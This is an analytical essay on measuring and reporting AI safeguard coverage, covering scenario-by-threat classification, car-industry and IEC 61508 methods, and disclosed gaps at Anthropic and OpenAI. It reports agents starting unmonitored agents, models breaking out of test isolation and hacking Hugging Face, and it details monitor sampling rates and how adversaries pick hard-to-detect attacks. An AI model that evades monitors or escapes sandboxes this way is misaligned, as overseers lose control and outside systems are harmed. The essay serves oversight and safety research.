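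A model's capability level can vary by threat. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models rank as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, but only Astra ranks as High for AI self-improvement. The same level can also require different safeguards for different threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that under the 2025 version, a High rating in biology called for safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A High rating in cybersecurity probably also called for safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

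### Threats that a safeguard does not address

A safeguard can run on every conversation in a scenario and still miss a threat it wasn't designed to catch. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is unusually clear about the scope limits of its safeguards. It covers AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic has since retired the ASL labels, but those limits still show why a developer should classify each threat separately.

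The report concentrates on people with basic scientific training who want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and who would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that protection is lower when a small amount of guidance would be enough, or when someone pursues a weapon by a route the company has not focused on. It considers these threats less likely. It is also unsure how long someone would need the model's help, since they might get a useful plan in a short exchange and carry it out without the model.

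The classifiers were narrower still, initially covering only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), although the capability threshold that led to ASL-3 referred to all four kinds of weapon. An operator that knew only that the model had "ASL-3 protections" could reasonably have assumed that the classifiers also covered chemical weapons. The model's refusal training did cover chemical weapons, but the classifiers, which were the main additional safeguard, did not.

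Results also varied within biology. In tests before release, the classifiers blocked 100% of the material from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of a public virology test and 64.6% of a public set of proxy questions about weapons. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything in the public sets, because their writers had left out the most hazardous questions. These tests measure effectiveness, although Anthropic calls them "coverage evaluations". A developer that published any one of the three percentages without describing the questions would mislead its readers.

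How long an attacker needs the model's help also matters. Anthropic expected that a publicly known and highly effective way around the classifiers would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needed reliable help for months would keep losing access, so the safeguard could be strong against them. But if those days fell at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in two weeks would be between 77% (1 − 0.9¹⁴) and 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁴). The safeguard would be much weaker against an attacker who needed only one day of help. Anthropic thought that such methods would usually make the model's answers worse, which would reduce the risk in both cases.

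### Two methods from the car industry

The safety case for an automated vehicle has to state its operational design domain, which is a more precise way to describe a setting. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the domain as the conditions in which a system is designed to work, which can include roads, weather and time of day. The domain of a motorway system might exclude snow and speeds above 130 km/h. If it starts to snow, the system has to hand over to the driver or, at higher levels of automation, bring the car to a safe stop.

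An AI developer could write a domain for each deployment scenario, much like the conditions that the imaginary developer attached to its staff coding tool. Software or staff must be able to check each condition. "Users whose employer has passed our vetting" would work as a boundary, but "users with legitimate aims" would not, because no system can observe a user's aims.

A developer also has a clear reason to reassess when the domain changes. In 2025, Anthropic committed to reviewing its safeguards before it released a new model, put an existing model on a new product surface, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Adding a powerful tool to an existing product should trigger the same review.

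A written domain does not establish that the system is safe inside it. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with this problem. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

- **Known safe:** engineers have identified the scenario and the car handles it acceptably.
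- **Known unsafe:** engineers have identified the scenario and the car may cause harm in it.
- **Unknown unsafe:** the car may cause harm, but nobody has identified the scenario.
- **Unknown safe:** nobody has identified the scenario, but the car would handle it acceptably.

Engineers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They test known unsafe scenarios directly, then improve the system or narrow its domain until the risk is acceptable. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios by driving on varied roads, simulating unusual combinations of events and studying what happens after release, since more tests of known scenarios would do little to find them.

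OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a case that fits this pattern. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In ISO 21448's terms, the failures moved from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and the company then tried to make them safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly separates fixed tests for known risks from other methods, including monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

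The comparison with cars has limits. A driving scenario can be as specific as a cyclist appearing from behind a parked van, while one AI deployment scenario contains thousands of situations that specific. Car engineers can also use ordinary driving to estimate how often undiscovered hazards occur. If 3,000 representative journeys produce no new hazard, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one journey in 1,000 would produce one (the upper limit is roughly 3/n for n journeys). An AI developer could apply the same calculation to the model's mistakes in a random sample of sessions, provided that reviewers would recognise them. It would not work for deliberate attacks, because attackers look for situations that nobody has tested.

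### An illustrative scheme with four classes

A reporting scheme for AI could borrow the stated conditions from the operational design domain and the distinction between known and unknown scenarios from ISO 21448. The scheme below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It assigns a class to each scenario-threat pair and assumes that the developer has set an acceptance criterion for residual risk.

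| Class | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Evidence from this setting, or one shown to be equivalent, indicates that residual risk meets the acceptance criterion | Allow use within the stated conditions; retest on a schedule and after any change |
| Partly controlled | At least one tested safeguard reduces the risk, but the evidence does not show that residual risk meets the criterion | Restrict use, name a person to close the gap by a set date, and tell affected operators |
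| Uncontrolled | The developer has assessed the threat, residual risk exceeds the criterion, and no tested safeguard reduces it | Stop the use, or remove the tool or ability that creates the risk |
| Not assessed | Nobody has examined this threat with the current model, tools and users | Treat as uncontrolled until someone completes an assessment |

A scenario can count as controlled without many safeguards if the developer has shown that the model cannot do much harm there. The consequences of "not assessed" should be at least as strict as those of "uncontrolled", because otherwise developers would have an incentive not to assess scenarios. If a change takes a pair outside the stated conditions, the pair should return to "not assessed" unless the developer can show that the old evidence still applies.

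Consider the imaginary developer with a public app and a staff coding tool, and suppose that it runs the same model in three more scenarios:

- The public app allows only text, and a tested classifier for biological weapons runs on every conversation.
- The interface for operators has the same classifier, but operators can add tools, and the monitor for misbehaviour covers only one of two request formats.
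- The staff coding tool has no classifier, and the monitor covers 60% of sessions.
- The contractor platform allows only text. Engineers assume that the classifier is on, but nobody has checked.
- An outside firm runs cybersecurity tests on its own machines, with vetted testers and no classifier. Nobody monitors the model or has tested its isolation.

Refusal training applies everywhere, and the developer's tests show that it reduces help with weapons but does not meet the acceptance criterion by itself.

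| Scenario | Help with a biological weapon | Help with a chemical weapon | Harmful action by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Controlled | Partly controlled | Controlled |
| Interface for operators | Controlled | Partly controlled | Partly controlled |
| Staff coding tool | Partly controlled | Partly controlled | Partly controlled |
| Contractor platform | Not assessed | Not assessed | Controlled |
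| Outside cybersecurity tests | Partly controlled | Partly controlled | Uncontrolled |

All five scenarios use the same model, so they would be in the same capability tier. Sorting them by how well the risk is controlled, as the table does, shows that the developer has two urgent tasks. The developer should stop the outside tests until someone has added and tested a safeguard against harmful action by the model. It should also check the contractor platform, which might take only an afternoon and could move the biological threat to "controlled".

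A single label for each scenario would lose much of this information. The public app would have to be labelled either "controlled", which would be wrong about chemical weapons, or "partly controlled", which would understate the protection against biological weapons.

The obvious weakness is that 8 of the 15 pairs are "partly controlled". A scenario where a monitor covers 60% of sessions and one where it covers 5% would both be in this class, and a developer could leave a scenario there for years by extending the deadline repeatedly. Readers therefore need the coverage figure beside the label, and a regulator should check how long each gap has been open. More classes would rank scenarios more finely, but assessors would probably disagree more often about how to classify each one.

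### Weights, unretained data and exempt users

Downloadable weights are difficult to fit into the scheme because the developer cannot enforce conditions on their use. The developer would have to classify the release by the worst use it can reasonably foresee, after skilled testers have tried to remove the refusal training. If the altered model still cannot give substantial help with a weapon, that threat is controlled in every setting. If it can, the threat is uncontrolled, and the developer can no longer take the usual action once people have copies. The developer therefore has to assess the weights before publishing them, and a classification of "not assessed" should be enough to prevent publication.

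Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not retain their data. A blocking classifier can still run, because it acts during the conversation, but later review becomes difficult or impossible. Anthropic notes that its after-the-fact monitoring is subject to retention and privacy constraints. The lack of later review matters most for the threat Anthropic regarded as most serious, in which someone asks dozens of questions over weeks. Each question might look harmless, and the developer cannot connect them without records.

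The developer should therefore treat customers with a privacy agreement as a separate scenario. It could rate sustained misuse there as controlled if tests showed that the classifier was sufficient without later review, but "partly controlled" seems more likely. Operators could help by keeping their own records and checking them for suspicious patterns. The agreements may still be worth offering, since hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want them.

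Vetted users who are exempt from a classifier also need their own row. The classifier deliberately covers none of their work, but other controls apply. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to show that these controls would provide equivalent assurance. The company examined each organisation's legitimacy and security, continued to monitor use, watched for leaked access keys and kept the right to turn the classifier back on. These measures are sensible, but the published report describes them without test results that would let an outsider judge whether they provide equivalent assurance.

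The number of exemptions also affects how a scenario is classified. Suppose thieves have a 0.1% chance of taking over any given exempt account in a year. With 50 accounts, the developer should expect one theft every 20 years, but with 10,000 it should expect ten a year. A scenario with a small group of exempt scientists could therefore count as controlled, and one with a very large group as only partly controlled, even if the developer vetted every person equally well.

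### Evidence that would favour one way of sorting

To compare the three methods fairly, developers would have to classify their scenarios by all three and record the results. A year later, an independent reviewer could check which method's worst class contained the most incidents without containing nearly every scenario. Suppose a method's worst class contains a quarter of the scenarios, and three unrelated incidents all occur in that class. If incidents were equally likely in every scenario, this would happen about 1.6% of the time (0.25³). Even a few serious incidents could therefore be informative, but only if the developer had fixed the classes beforehand.

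Recorded incidents are weaker evidence. The Hugging Face breach counts against relying on capability alone, but anyone sorting the scenarios now already knows about it, and that may influence how they sort. Recorded incidents also depend on where people looked. A closely monitored public app may produce a long list of misuse, while an unmonitored test environment produces none and appears safe. A reviewer could reduce this bias by examining the same number of randomly chosen sessions in each scenario, wherever records exist.

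Different teams should also be able to sort scenarios consistently. Developers could test this within weeks by giving two teams the same evidence and having them sort the same 20 scenarios separately. If the teams agreed on 19 scenarios when sorting by setting but only 11 when sorting by residual risk, a regulator would have good reason to base legal duties on setting and use the residual-risk classes only as guidance. If the teams agreed almost as often on residual risk, the regulator would have little reason to accept setting, which is a cruder measure.

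## Whether a developer can list every scenario in which its model runs

Two teams could agree on how to classify 20 deployment scenarios and still misjudge the developer's risk if the developer also runs its model in a 21st. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the developer's total residual risk, so it is counted as if it were perfectly safe. The class "not assessed" does not solve this, because people can only classify scenarios they know exist.

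In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed settings in which a safeguard they used elsewhere had not been running. In the largest case, the gap had lasted almost a year. These gaps occurred even though developers decide who gets access to a model and can usually see the traffic.

### Anthropic's human feedback platforms

Anthropic began using blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not screen any conversations on the human feedback platforms that its contractors use. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August risk report, says roughly 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges on these platforms over that period, and Mowshowitz gives the same figures.

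Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking a known kind of weapon, the less demanding of its two weapons threat models. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of rating a fixed set of answers. The platforms resembled a public app, except that sign-up was slower and the app's classifiers were absent.

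The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers flagged. Staff who looked for alerts from the platforms would have found none, even if someone had misused the platforms.

Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. In its August report, Anthropic admits that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also corrects the February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

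### What the review of old transcripts can show

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen what people had written on the platforms for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served harmless or harmful ends.

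This is good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence that no careful individual misused them. The Next Web does not report how often the screening would miss a harmful conversation, and screening only the human side could miss one with innocent-looking questions but harmful answers. The security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the screened material as "retained transcripts", so the review could not have covered any that Anthropic had deleted.

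Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts could also hide misuse, because red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job and a malicious one would be hard to tell from the rest. Anthropic noted that, before April 2026, someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If 10 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 10 about 43% of the time.

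Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. However, its threat model involves someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that person could have spread the questions over many short conversations. The length of each conversation is therefore less informative than all the questions each contractor asked over the eleven months. A reviewer would have to link the transcripts by person to see those questions together.

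Even so, Anthropic is probably right that nobody built a weapon this way, since very few people try. That is consistent with the correction to the February rating, because a rating describes the harm that could reasonably have been expected at the time and can be wrong even if no harm followed.

The discovery also led Anthropic to think it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sound, because a gap this large and long-lasting is evidence about the company's checks as well as about one setting. The August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, supports it further by describing misconfigured filters that failed to keep certain unwanted transcripts out of training data for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Those filters protect training, not a deployment scenario, but in both cases staff assumed that a safeguard was working when it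 was not.

A list of planned uses also can't include uses that nobody at the developer planned, as a second failure on the feedback platforms shows. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. They could access Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get model weights or customer data.

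### Agents that start other agents

A gap in monitoring can also spread from one agent to others. Before jobs were deleted on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters, old instructions had led an employee's unmonitored agent to start more unmonitored agents. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

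Help Net Security reported a similar problem at OpenAI in October, saying that the company's coding agents had, in several cases, launched workloads that ran without monitoring. The people responsible for a list of scenarios may know that staff use coding agents, and may have checked that monitoring covers those agents, without knowing what else the agents have started. If agents can create new settings in minutes, a list that staff update every quarter will often be out of date.

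### Test environments with the wrong description

A developer can also list a setting but describe it wrongly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. A list of scenarios could have included all four evaluations and still wrongly recorded the most important safeguard, isolation, as present.

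Anthropic found the incidents only through a retrospective search that began after events at OpenAI. It disclosed three on 30 July. The fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems, happened in January but came to light only in August, after Anthropic had already searched once and published the results.

It is also unclear how much the initial search covered. Mowshowitz takes 141,006 to be the number of runs in which a model had unintended internet access. US Rep. Casar's office (2026), writing to Anthropic, treats it as the number of runs the company reviewed. If 141,006 is the number reviewed, three incidents amount to one in every 47,000 runs examined, and the number of runs with internet access might be much smaller. If all of those runs had access, isolation had failed on a very large scale, even though few models did anything harmful. Casar's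 office also asked which models, periods and types of evaluation the figure covered, and said Anthropic had not fully answered.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". The company had underestimated the main model involved and was not monitoring it, as its chief scientist later acknowledged. Yet according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

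If that is right, OpenAI had an effective safeguard but was not running it where it was needed, so in the earlier formula, effectiveness was high and coverage was zero. The claim deserves some caution, because it is easier to show that a safeguard detects a known incident than to predict that it would have caught an unknown one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. More monitoring would have produced more warnings, but someone would still have had to respond to them.

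### Why the gaps lasted

Most of these gaps involved an exemption or a weaker standard for internal work. There are often good reasons for such exceptions, such as the need to test a model's full abilities, but "internal" can cover far more people than anyone intended. On the feedback platforms, the label fitted the purpose of the traffic, which was to train Anthropic's models, but the risk depended on the users, who were 50,000 people Anthropic had not vetted.

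In two of the cases, one fault disabled both the safeguard and the records that should have revealed its absence, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The setting on the feedback platforms removed both the blocking and the flags, and the employee's agents had neither monitoring nor logs. For its evaluations, Anthropic had the transcripts all along and could search them once it had a reason to, but nobody did for months.

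Developers often discovered these cases by chance or through an outsider. Anthropic learned about the access key from a tip, about the unmonitored agents because they had deleted jobs, and about the evaluations after another company's incident. OpenAI investigated internally before it contacted Hugging Face, but it learned that it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

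Published cases probably overstate how often gaps are found by chance, since a company has little reason to announce a gap that its own staff found and closed quickly. The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the missing classifiers, so an internal check may have found the problem, although eleven months late. Still, a developer should not depend on outsiders to notice gaps. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but if a contractor had quietly received help with a weapon, no victim would have raised the alarm until much later.

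### Building the list from traffic records

A list of scenarios that staff write from memory or from product plans will contain only the settings they know about. A developer could start from its traffic instead, because every request to a model it hosts uses its computers and should leave some record. Staff could group the requests by source, model version and the safeguards that ran, then match each group to an entry on the list. Any group without a match would be a scenario missing from the list.

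Comparing two counts would reveal many gaps. If a classifier is supposed to check every exchange, the number of classifier results should equal the number of exchanges. For the feedback platforms, the comparison would have shown zero results for 133 million exchanges. The two counts have to come from separate systems, because otherwise one setting can remove both. Anthropic probably could have made this comparison, because enough raw transcripts survived for its review.

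Random sampling would help a developer find settings that do not fit any expected category. Suppose a developer examined one in every 5,000 exchanges from all its traffic and recorded which safeguards had run. Over the eleven months, the sample would have included about 26,600 exchanges from the feedback platforms. However, a setting with only 1,000 exchanges would have about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample at all.

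Staff would not have found every gap in these cases from traffic records. The employee's agents left no logs, so staff would have needed other evidence, such as records of the jobs running on the cluster. In the traffic records, the evaluations with internet access would have matched their entries on the list, and only a test of the connection would have shown that the entries were wrong. A developer may have no records of models that run on a partner's machines or from downloaded weights.

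Anthropic's policy sets a goal of "eyes on everything", which would partly provide this kind of inventory. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them. But it plans to reach this state by the time its models cross a threshold for automating AI research, and Mowshowitz finds only marginal progress so far. Some settings already lack classifiers and monitors, well before that threshold, so there is a strong case for building the inventory sooner.

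AI could also reduce the work of searching. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything the company knew. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review with three criticisms, which Anthropic accepted as fair. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A developer could use a similar review to look for settings missing from its list, but should not rely on the result alone. The model can search only what people have recorded, and in Anthropic's case it was helping to assess its own risks.

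### Stopping work that lacks a safeguard

A developer can also make the safeguard a condition of running the model. OpenAI's October plan would do this for monitoring by terminating workloads that lack an adequate monitoring safety case. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its standard ones.

Such a rule works without a complete list. If someone forgets a setting, the model stops working there and users complain. If Anthropic had applied this rule to its classifiers in May 2025, the contractors would have been unable to work, and staff would probably have fixed the problem within a day.

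That assumes the rule would have overridden the internal-use setting. The platforms were in effect running under an exemption, and a rule that accepted all exemptions would have let them continue. A developer therefore has to control exemptions as carefully as the model. Each exemption should have a named owner, a stated reason, an expiry date and a limit on the number of people it covers. A limit of 500 people on the internal-use setting would have stopped the feedback platforms at 1% of their eventual users.

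If strict rules often interrupt legitimate research, staff will ask for more exemptions, and managers under pressure may grant broad ones. A rule that checks whether a monitor is on does not establish that the monitor works or that anyone reads its alerts. Such a rule also applies only on systems the developer controls, whereas Anthropic's reported evaluation incidents took place in other organisations' environments.

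Despite these limits, an automatic stop would probably prevent more harm than an inventory, because it acts before the gap has lasted for months. The inventory is still necessary to check what the rule has missed and who is using its exemptions.

### What outsiders can find

Outsiders do not share the staff's assumptions about what is switched on. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and it considered none as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. Mowshowitz initially took this as good news, but was less reassured when he reflected that it implies Anthropic already knew of more serious weaknesses.

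The value of an outside search depends heavily on its scope. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period made sense for explaining the attack because it included many of the key events. It was much less suitable for finding out how long models had run without adequate monitoring, because the warning signs that Axios describes appeared weeks earlier. An investigator looking for missing scenarios needs to be able to follow evidence to other dates, teams and vendors.

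One developer's disclosure can also prompt a search at another, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other companies will check for the same gaps. In August, however, The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. A regulator could make this more reliable by asking every developer about each disclosed gap and setting a deadline for the answer. Aviation authorities do something similar when they find a dangerous defect in one aircraft and order inspections of others of the same type.

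### How common such gaps are

The known cases cannot show how many gaps remain, because they include only the ones that someone found and a company disclosed. A developer could get a rough estimate by running two independent searches. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching and marking some of the animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one search finds n₁ unlisted settings, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

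N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose staff find 12 unlisted settings in traffic records, and an outside team finds 10 by interviewing employees and vendors. If six settings appear in both sets, the estimated total is 20. The two searches found 16 different settings, so about four have yet to be found. The estimate will usually be too low if some settings are hard to find by either method, for example because they leave no records and few people know about them. It would still be much more informative than the developer saying it believes its list is complete.

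Developers also need to know how long gaps stay open, because the average number open at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If four appear each year and each lasts nine months, three are open on average. If staff found and closed each one after a month, the average would fall from three to one-third, even if they made just as many mistakes. To estimate how long gaps last, a small, trusted team could run a weak and harmless model in a few settings without a required safeguard and measure how long other staff take to notice.

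The best evidence on how common the problem is would come from conducting the same search at several developers over the same period. Each developer would have to report every gap, including those it closed quickly, and how many people and exchanges each gap affected. If five developers searched thoroughly and found only brief gaps affecting a few people, the failure on Anthropic's feedback platforms would look unusual. If most of them found a large setting that had lacked a safeguard for months, regulators would have good reason to require automatic stops and regular outside searches. In either case, a coverage report should explain how the developer compiled its list, when someone last searched for missing scenarios and how many they found.

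## How to measure and state partial coverage

A percentage is more precise than the statement that a classifier runs on "most" traffic, but it can also mislead. It looks exact even when the developer has divided by the wrong total or tested the safeguard on the wrong attacks.

### Choosing the denominator

The imaginary developer with three deployment scenarios could truthfully report coverage of 97.2% by traffic, 88% by inherent risk, or other figures. Suppose 500,000 people use its public app, 480,000 use products that operators have built on the customer interface, and 20,000 work on the contractor platform. Suppose the uncovered fifth of the interface's traffic comes from one product with 240,000 users.

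| Denominator | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0 | 97.2% |
| Inherent risk | (10 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / 15 | 88% |
| Users | (500,000 + 240,000) / 1,000,000 | 74% |
| Scenarios, counted equally | (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 | 60% |

The same system can have several coverage figures, depending on whether coverage is weighted by traffic, users, inherent risk or something else. A developer that wants to look good will usually choose traffic, because most traffic comes from ordinary use of the app, where safeguards tend to be strongest. Counting users makes more sense when the threat is that any one person might misuse the model. Only weighting by inherent risk gives the correct residual risk, but inherent risk can't be counted from logs. It is probably best to report coverage separately for each scenario, using a quantity that can be counted, such as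 requests or users, and to give an overall figure only alongside the weights used to calculate it.

Coverage within a scenario also depends on the unit being counted. If a monitor picks 0.2% of exchanges at random, it will read at least one exchange in about 55% of sessions that contain 400 exchanges (1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰). The developer could therefore report coverage of 0.2% of exchanges or 55% of these sessions. Similarly, the security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that one monitor checks 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but that roughly half of the text from such agents reaches that monitor at some point, probably because the monitor also reads earlier steps.

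Two figures for OpenAI's monitoring coverage differ much more. In March 2026, the company said less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. METR later estimated that, for agents running on GPT-5.5 or on models that match or exceed it, only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic was "eligible" for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate came from a review of the system as it existed on and before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

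METR's estimate of the uncovered share was at least 60 times as large as OpenAI's (6% against 0.1%). Both could be right, because they cover different traffic at different times. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's March figure would have had little reason to ask about agents that OpenAI had not counted. Counting what is "eligible" for monitoring also overstates how much is monitored, because a monitor that samples will not read everything it is allowed to read.

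### Diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508

The process industry has a standard way to express how much a safety system detects. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A failure in such a system is dangerous if it would leave the valve open at the wrong moment. The system runs checks on itself, and diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these checks detect:

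DC = D / (D + U)

where D is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect and U the rate of those they miss. Failures that merely shut the plant down unnecessarily do not count. Despite its name, diagnostic coverage corresponds to the product ce in the earlier formula for residual risk, and not to coverage alone.

IEC 61508 grades checking techniques as low, medium or high, with reference values of 60%, 90% and 99%. ISO 13849, a related standard for machinery, uses the same values as the boundaries between bands.

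| Diagnostic coverage | Band | Dangerous failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | None | More than 40% |
| 60% to just under 90% | Low | More than 10%, up to 40% |
| 90% to just under 99% | Medium | More than 1%, up to 10% |
| 99% and above | High | 1% or less |

The calculation depends on a list of the ways each part can fail, and leaving one out can inflate the result. Suppose a type of pressure sensor has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. The reading freezes in 600 of them, the electronics fail in 300, and the reading slowly drifts in 100. The checks detect every frozen reading, 90% of the electronic failures and none of the drift. Diagnostic coverage is therefore (600 + 270 + 0) / 1,000, or 87%, which is "low". If the engineers had never thought of drift, they would have calculated 870 / 900, or about 97%, which is "medium".

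Engineers can limit this problem by studying the repair records of thousands of identical sensors. An AI developer has no such records for a new model. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack scenarios. Those scenarios served as the list of failures, so the result depends on which attacks their writers imagined.

Even if the list is complete, the 87% can overstate coverage against an adversary. It is an average weighted by how often each failure occurs, which depends on physics. A person or a misaligned model may instead choose an attack because it is hard to detect. An adversary who could choose freely among the sensor's three failures would choose drift every time, and the checks would detect 0%. A developer should therefore report its worst result among the types of attack it tested, as well as the average.

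IEC 61508 uses failure rates only for random hardware failures. For design and software mistakes, it sets requirements on how engineers work, because such mistakes do not occur at a steady rate. A model's misbehaviour is more like a design mistake than a worn-out part. AI developers could usefully copy the standard's practice of measuring coverage as a share of dangerous events instead of all traffic, but a "high" rating would imply that they know more about failures than any of them does.

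### The sampling rates that developers have published

Anthropic's August report gives unusually detailed rates for after-the-fact monitoring of internal use. The security blog's table and Mowshowitz's condensed quotation give the same rates, including the often-repeated 0.2%. The right-hand column below, calculated from these rates, shows how many harmful actions it takes for there to be at least an even chance that the monitor has read one, if it picks actions independently.

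| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Actions for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All | 1 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | Requests and output | 25% | 3 |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Requests and output | 0.2% | 347 |
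| All traffic | Requests and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

The categories overlap, so adding the rates does not give a total. The monitor that reads requests and output also checks everything that the output-only monitor flags. The rates apply only to "most internal users", and Anthropic excludes steps in which the model does not use a tool and some non-coding use, although it logs most of that non-coding use. Anthropic extended its monitoring after the report's coverage date of 15 July, so the August rates are out of date.

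The 0.2% applies to a leftover category of internal traffic, so it does not mean that Anthropic reviews only 0.2% of what its agents do. The security blog claims that all the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating occurred in this category. That is hard to reconcile with the blog's statement that the higher rating came mainly from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The claim might hold for evaluations that Anthropic ran itself, but the blog offers no evidence for it.

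OpenAI's 5% has a different meaning. Its internal monitoring screens activity quickly, and a more thorough reviewer examines whatever the screen flags. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that was not flagged. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the screen detects unknown kinds of misalignment.

Two workloads, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, skip the screen and go straight to the reviewer, so they get more scrutiny than the rest. A reader told only that they skip the screen could easily conclude that nobody monitors them. The reviewer examines them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For long tasks, the delay before review matters as much as the percentage of activity reviewed,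 because reviewing all activity cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

A random 5% recheck will miss about 95% of the harmful cases that got past the screen, but it is much more useful for estimating how many there were. If the reviewer finds five harmful cases in the sample, the developer can estimate that the screen missed about 100 in total (5 / 0.05), provided the reviewer recognises every harmful case it sees. The developer would tell readers more by publishing the number of cases found this way than by publishing only the sampling rate.

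### What a test without failures proves

Counting can establish coverage, but a developer has to test effectiveness, and a good safeguard may pass every test. That does not mean that it never fails. Suppose the safeguard misses each harmful attempt with probability p. The chance that it misses none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, statisticians look for the value of p at which a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

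(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a safeguard that stops all 300 harmful attempts in a test could still miss up to about 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence. For a service that faces 10,000 harmful attempts a year, that means up to about 100 successes. If the safeguard stops all of 3,000, the bound falls to about 0.1%, or about 10 successes a year. A developer with only 300 tests therefore has no basis for claiming that its safeguard stops 99.9% of harmful attempts.

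The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 30 versions of each of 100 questions, and all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The rule also assumes that whoever scores the tests recognises every failure, and if they notice only half, the bound doubles.

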